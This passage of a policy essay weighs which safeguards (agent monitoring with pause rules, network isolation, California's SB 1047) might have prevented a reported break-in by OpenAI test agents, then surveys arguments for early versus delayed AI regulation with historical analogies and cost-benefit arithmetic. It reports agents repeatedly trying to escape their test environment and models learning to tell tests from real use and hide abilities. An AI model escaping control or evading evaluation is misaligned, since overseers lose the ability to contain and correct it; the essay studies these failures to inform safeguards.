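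A monitor prevents harm only if somebody acts on its alerts. On 27 June an alert arrived, the responders correctly identified its source, and the test continued. OpenAI has since told staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alerts are false. The June alert was real, so this rule would have stopped the test if OpenAI had classed the alert among the most severe.

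The rule is only practical if false alarms are rare. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If a monitor watched 30,000 of them and wrongly raised a severe alert for one in a thousand, staff would get 30 false alarms and have half an hour to resolve each one. With that many, either staff soon learn to dismiss the alerts or the tests hardly run.

Stopping a test also achieves little if the cause remains when the test resumes. OpenAI halted the activity on 5 July, but the agents were back online less than a day after the tests restarted. Bundy's remark about streetcars applies here too, since each new batch of agents made thousands more attempts to get out.

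With a 60% to 90% chance of a timely alert, a 50% to 90% chance that staff stopped the tests, and a 60% to 90% chance that they did not restart them with the same problem, monitoring would have had an 18% to 73% chance of preventing the break-in. This range is wider than the one for network isolation because people have to make two correct decisions, one about stopping the tests and one about restarting them.

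### The estimates side by side

The adoption figures below are the least certain, since they concern what Newsom or OpenAI's managers would have decided with the knowledge they had.

| Action | Chance of prevention if adopted | Chance of adoption in time | Chance of both | Records that would narrow the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs SB 1047 | 3–26% | 15–40% | 0.4–10% | The model's training cost; OpenAI's reports to the state under SB 53; its legal advice on reporting |
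| OpenAI blocks every route to the internet before 7 July | 41–81% | 10–30% | 4–24% | The decision to restart the tests; a map of the network as it was in July |
| OpenAI monitors these tests and pauses them after severe alerts | 18–73% | 15–40% | 3–29% | Messages about the May and June warnings; the monitor's results on incidents it was not tuned on; its rate of false alarms |

The company measures were much more likely to work than the bill because they acted directly on the agents. SB 1047 could have prevented the break-in only by making OpenAI more likely to take such measures. This allows a rough check on the bill's range. If the bill had raised the chance that OpenAI adopted monitoring with a pause rule by 20 percentage points, and that measure had a 45% chance of working, the bill would have had a 9% chance of preventing the break-in by that route, which falls within the range.

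The record of the June decision could change these figures most. If the on-call staff advised against stopping because they did not know about the May escape, better escalation would have had a good chance of working, and so would SB 1047's reporting duty. If they knew and thought the risk acceptable, a legal duty would have had to overcome that judgment. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Any summary from the first half of 2026 would show how seriously OpenAI took the danger before it knew the outcome.

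None of these estimates shows that an action would have been worthwhile. A pause in testing delays research, including the hacking tests OpenAI uses to decide which safeguards its products need. OpenAI reports that its response to the break-in caused "significant cost and delays", but has not published a figure.

### Why incident databases rarely settle the question

Several organisations collect reports of AI failures, but these collections are of limited use for working out which safeguards prevent them. The AI Incident Database entry on this break-in has a short summary and a sequence of dates, and its editors had to infer the date of the incident from Hugging Face's account. Such an entry can establish that something happened, but the facts a prevention claim depends on, such as the June decision or the gap in monitoring, become public only if a company discloses them.

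A database of incidents also selects on the outcome, because it leaves out the tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose 60 of OpenAI's 80 alleged losses of control happened in tests without a monitor and 20 in tests with one. Those counts alone make monitoring look effective, but the comparison depends on how many tests of each kind OpenAI ran. If it ran 6,000 unmonitored tests, their incident rate was 1%. The monitored rate would be 4% if it ran 500 monitored tests, which makes monitoring look harmful, and 0.5% if it ran 4,000, which makes it look helpful. Even with the right number of tests, the rates could mislead, because a monitor changes what gets counted by finding incidents that would otherwise go unnoticed.

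Official reporting will not fill this gap soon, because SB 53 exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law, and its threshold excluded this case anyway. A more useful record would cover a random sample of tests, including uneventful ones. For each test, it would list which safeguards were running, whether an agent tried to get out, how long staff took to notice and whether they stopped the test.

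METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of individual incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that these would examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address it. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In its own six days at OpenAI, it examined the agents' reasoning in detail but not the training, the safeguards or the company's response, which matter most for deciding what would have prevented the break-in. California's lawsuit may bring out some records of these. Smalley reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information and redacted messages, but a court can order the company to produce more.

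## Arguing for AI rules before the harm occurs

A prevention claim can also be about the future. Someone who argues for an AI law today is claiming that a harm is likely and that the law would prevent some of it. The four links still apply, but nobody yet knows whether the harm will occur, so supporters and opponents also disagree about how long to wait for evidence.

### The case for acting early

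Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises research on AI risks for governments without recommending policies, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, they write, while evidence about the risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The previous edition warned only that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds that a bad rule can be hard to remove, which is Collingridge's dilemma applied to rules instead of technologies.

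Waiting may not produce better evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models have become more likely to tell a test from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous abilities.

In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues write that the chance to set up effective AI rules may not last, and that delay would be extremely harmful if the gravest forecasts are right. Mueller disputes their internet example, but they also argue that sound predictions count as evidence, because nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. They add that ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. However, those researchers could rely on physics, while a forecast of harm from AI also depends on what people will do with AI.

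Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding proof can delay regulation. Members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 in 2024 wrote that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before, and that companies choose what to disclose. For example, after Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft never published an account of what had gone wrong.

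They also point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew safely nine times before it exploded in 1986. If each flight had carried a one in ten risk of disaster, there would still have been a 39% chance of nine safe flights in a row, so a short run of successes is weak evidence that a technology is safe.

The historical argument is less persuasive. Industries did call for more research in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, but the list includes only harms that proved real. A company facing a costly rule would ask for more proof whether or not its product was dangerous, so the request is weak evidence either way.

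Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, such as a ban on releasing certain models, from process rules, which govern how they do it, such as a duty to register models or report incidents. Having little evidence can justify postponing a ban, but it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty sooner, because reporting produces evidence. They list 15 such process measures. They answer the objection that these would burden developers by saying that the leading companies had already promised to carry out the most demanding ones. Those promises also limit the benefit, because requiring companies to do what they would do anyway prevents little harm.

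### The case for waiting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the best-known case against early restrictions in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute in 2025. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to unfold over decades. They want governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. They think drastic measures against a hypothetical superintelligence would make things much worse. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, their argument implies that safety laws written now to prevent catastrophe would target the wrong problems.

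The Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) treats a measure as extraordinary to the extent that it responds to anticipated harm, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It argues that the more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

Their precedents include the American government's limits on exporting encryption software. The government also opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Another precedent is the first draft of a 1995 Senate bill, which would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The export limits and the proposed ban both look unwise now, so these examples are as selective as Casper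 and colleagues' list of real harms.

They argue that, in practice, restrictions on AI models would not work for long. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best ones, so keeping a dangerous model off the market delays the danger by a few months at most. They would rather pay people to find software flaws, help schools and hospitals defend their computers, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

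But resilience measures also have to be adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that resilience requires many agencies to cooperate, that the American government is bad at this, and that its efforts so far have been underwhelming. Comparing a well-funded resilience programme with a leaky restriction ignores this difficulty. Restrictions and resilience can also support each other, since a few months' delay from a restriction is worth more if hospitals use the time to repair their systems.

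The journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay prompted their reply, agrees with them about AI's slow economic effects. He is more pessimistic than they are about its risks because even developers do not know what abilities will emerge in new models. Someone can therefore accept the "normal technology" view of jobs and growth and still favour early safety rules.

### When using a technology is the best way to learn

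Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the dispute over two periods. In each period, a government decides how much of the economy adopts AI. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, damage d, which is larger than b. The government initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ, and multiplies second-period results by δ, a number below 1, because they come later.

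Gans assumes that harm comes to light only through use. If AI is harmful and a third of the economy adopts it, the government has a one in three chance of finding out in the first period. Full adoption settles the question. If the government can then withdraw AI, adopting it fully at the start is worthwhile when

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b > 0

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the second-period benefit, which the government receives only if AI has proved harmless. The table shows how much of the economy should adopt AI in the first period when b is 1, d is 4 and δ is 0.9. The figures come from Gans's payoff formulas, because some of the solutions printed in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebra errors.

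| Chance that AI is harmful | Nothing to learn | Learning from use, withdrawal possible | Learning from use, withdrawal impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 69% |
| 27% | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At a 35% chance of harm, the government expects to lose 0.4 in the first period by adopting AI. If it can reverse the decision, it adopts AI anyway, because it expects to gain 0.585 in the second period. If it cannot, it should limit adoption at first, even at a 20% chance of harm, when the odds favour AI, and extend AI to everyone only if no harm appears.

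The conclusion changes if laboratory tests can find the harm without anyone adopting AI, because using AI then provides no extra information and there is no reason to hurry. With a 20% chance of harm and no way to withdraw, the government should wait if the laboratory has more than a 37% chance of detecting a real harm in the first period.

Gans's model deals poorly with harms that take years to appear, because it counts each period without visible damage as evidence of safety. Years without visible damage would have proved little about leaded petrol or asbestos. The model also assumes that damage grows in proportion to adoption, but the Hugging Face break-in came from tests, mostly of an AI model that nobody had adopted. Gans had in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, and his model suits job losses best.

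Withdrawal may also be possible in principle but not in practice, as when OxyContin users moved to heroin after the drug was reformulated. The closest equivalent for an AI product is a model with public weights, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

The model gives some support for building resilience. If better defences cut the damage d from 4 to 2, a government with nothing to learn would adopt AI whenever the probability of harm was below 50%, rather than below 25%.

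### Early rules that disappointed

Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, looks for lessons for AI in nineteenth-century transport laws. On 25 April 1838 all four boilers of the steamboat Moselle exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing. Congress passed a safety law within eleven weeks. The law required inspections but did not define a safe boiler, and it required owners to carry "suitable" lifeboats but did not specify how many. Local judges chose the inspectors, and most people who understood steamboats had a financial interest in building them.

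In July 1852 the Henry Clay caught fire on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least 70 people died. Lindsey infers that an inspector had licensed the boat. Thirty-three days later Congress passed a stricter law that specified boiler materials, required pressure tests, set the number of lifeboats and made pilots and engineers obtain licences, but enforcement stayed local. In 1865 the Sultana exploded with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, killing over 1,700. Congress created a national inspection service in 1871.

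The 1838 law failed mainly at the effect link, since an owner could obey it and still run a dangerous boat. The 1852 law was specific enough to work, but its compliance link was weak. The number of lives either law saved is harder to estimate, because Lindsey describes the worst wrecks without giving the number of voyages, and river traffic may have been growing. He allows that the 1838 law may have achieved its own modest aim of "better" security.

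The steamboat laws are also poor evidence against acting early. Congress first acted in 1838, in a hurry after a disaster and 31 years after Robert Fulton's Clermont steamed up the Hudson. Inspection is a process rule, and a vague one can give passengers false confidence, so such rules are not always as harmless as Casper and colleagues suggest.

Britain's red flag law came at an earlier stage of its technology's development. From 1865 every self-propelled road vehicle needed a crew of three, one of whom walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. The speed limit was four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons and had already killed people. Carriage and railway companies also lobbied for the limits. One member of Parliament objected that slower engines would obstruct traffic more. The law also applied to the one-ton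 motor cars that followed, and Parliament kept the flag requirement until 1896.

The law probably delayed Britain's car industry by ten to fourteen years at most, though it may also have discouraged inventors. Karl Benz and Gottlieb Daimler introduced the petrol engine to the public between 1882 and 1886, so the law had few cars to hold back for most of its first two decades. Lindsey repeats the common claim that the law cost Britain its lead in car-making but does not try to prove it, and these dates suggest a smaller effect.

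SB 1047 could have had the opposite problem, covering too little as computing costs fell. Lindsey cites a projection that the cost of reaching the bill's computing threshold would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, far below the bill's $100 million cost threshold. The state could have changed the computing threshold starting in 2027, but could not have lowered the cost threshold.

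American drug laws were too weak at first and may later have been too strict. The law of 1906 required accurate labels but no proof of safety before sale, and in 1911 the Supreme Court ruled that it did not forbid false claims about what a drug could cure. In 1962, after thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that this had cut the number of new drugs by more than half and had cost patients more than it saved them. Critics replied that the number had started falling before 1962 and had also fallen in other countries. Both points challenge his assumption about how many drugs would have appeared without the law. Congress had changed the rule for the whole country at once, so researchers could not settle the question by comparing states with and without it.

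### When a rule pays

Suppose a harm would cost 100, in any unit, and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. A rule that costs 2 and cuts the risk by 30% saves 3 and is worth having. If it cuts the risk by only 15%, it saves 1.5 and is not. In general a rule pays when

p × H × r > C

where p is the chance of the harm, H its size, r the share of the risk that the rule removes and C the rule's cost. Here the rule has to remove at least 20% of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of harm at 50% needs only a 4% reduction, while someone who puts it at 2% would reject the rule even if it worked perfectly. Advocates and sceptics who argue only about how dangerous AI is are therefore leaving out r, which depends on compliance, effect and substitution.

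The same example can include timing. Suppose the rule is equally likely to cut the risk by 30% or by 5%, and nobody knows which. Adopting it now saves 1.75 on average and costs 2, a loss of 0.25. Suppose instead that the government first requires a year of reporting, which costs 0.2 and shows which figure is right. If the risk and the rule's cost are spread evenly over ten years, waiting a year reduces both the rule's savings and its cost by a tenth. The government then adopts the rule only if it cuts the risk by 30%, in which case the net gain over the full ten years would have been 1. The expected gain from waiting is therefore 0.5 × 0.9 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.25.

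This result supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules, but it depends on the government being able to act later. If companies have an even chance of blocking the rule after a year, the expected gain falls to 0.025, which illustrates the California report's argument about policy windows. If half of the risk falls in the first year, the rule is no longer worth adopting by the time the evidence arrives, even if it works. LawAI, a research institute, recommends that governments concentrate on "optionality", or being ready to respond to a broad range of outcomes. In this example, that means raising the chance that a government can still act when it knows more.

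### Good practice for advocates and sceptics

Anyone who proposes a rule should name it and explain how it would prevent the harm, since requiring "suitable" lifeboats can have a different effect from requiring a fixed number. Narayanan and Kapoor also ask people who want to restrict AI models to say how far they would go, for example whether they would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. Sceptics should be equally precise. A 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy set four milestones for researchers and policymakers, including a classification of risks, but Casper and colleagues object that nobody could tell when these had been reached.

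Both sides should record their predictions before the outcome is known, as Quiggin did with the year 2000 bug. Narayanan and Kapoor say they have tried to make predictions that can show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, but they attach no probabilities to them. With probabilities, the predictions could be scored. One common score is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting the result as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If an advocate of early rules gives a certain kind of incident a 60% chance by the end of 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%, the advocate scores 0.16 and the sceptic 0.81 if it happens. If it does not, they score 0.36 and 0.01. It takes many such forecasts to tell skill from luck.

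If-then commitments let the two sides agree on a rule while disagreeing about the risk. A company or government promises in advance that a certain safeguard will follow if a test finds a certain dangerous ability. The rule that cuts the risk by only 15% has an expected net loss of 0.5 if it applies from the start. If it instead takes effect only after a warning test that catches 90% of real dangers in time and gives a false alarm in 20% of harmless cases, the test triggers the rule 27% of the time. The expected cost is then 0.54 and the expected saving is 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35, so the rule has an expected net gain of 0.81.

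AI companies already make such commitments. Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most of these plans are voluntary. Anthropic had promised stronger safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 it warned that its next model might well need them, and in May it applied them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were necessary. This is evidence that a company can keep such a promise, but weaker evidence that every company would, since Anthropic wrote the threshold and ran the tests itself. A safeguard that applies unless tests rule out the danger will produce more false alarms than one that applies only after tests confirm it, but it protects people better if a model hides its abilities.

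Near misses should be reported too, because disasters are too rare to learn from quickly. Lion Air had a near miss the day before its 737 MAX crashed. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that incidents like the Hugging Face break-in could go unreported under European law if regulators read it narrowly. It cites two other cases that came to light later, one at the software library RubyGems in May 2026 and the other a breach of an Australian government health portal that June. Companies also have a reason not to write problems down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. They suggest letting courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors, so that keeping thin records becomes a liability too.

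Governments can make a rule's effect easier to judge by introducing the rule in stages. Researchers could compare the five triplicate states with the others to study OxyContin, but they had no such comparison for the drug law of 1962. Comparing states would work less well for AI, because companies sell the same models everywhere. A regulator could instead choose companies at random to follow the rule earlier. If six of twelve companies began a year before the others and then had the six best results in the same outside safety test, the chance of that happening by luck alone would be 1 in 924. But twelve companies are too few to reveal a small effect, and a regulator who thinks a catastrophe is close would not want to let six of them wait.

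Finally, each side should say in advance what would show that it was wrong. An advocate might accept that a reporting duty has failed if, after three years, no report has led a company or regulator to change anything. The law could then expire unless legislators renew it. Such an expiry date would have forced Parliament to reconsider the red flag rule long before 1896. Three years without harm should not count as success by themselves, just as the absence of rats in the town did not prove that its rat preventers worked. A sceptic who says the evidence is too weak should name the test result or incident that would be enough, and the rule they would then support.
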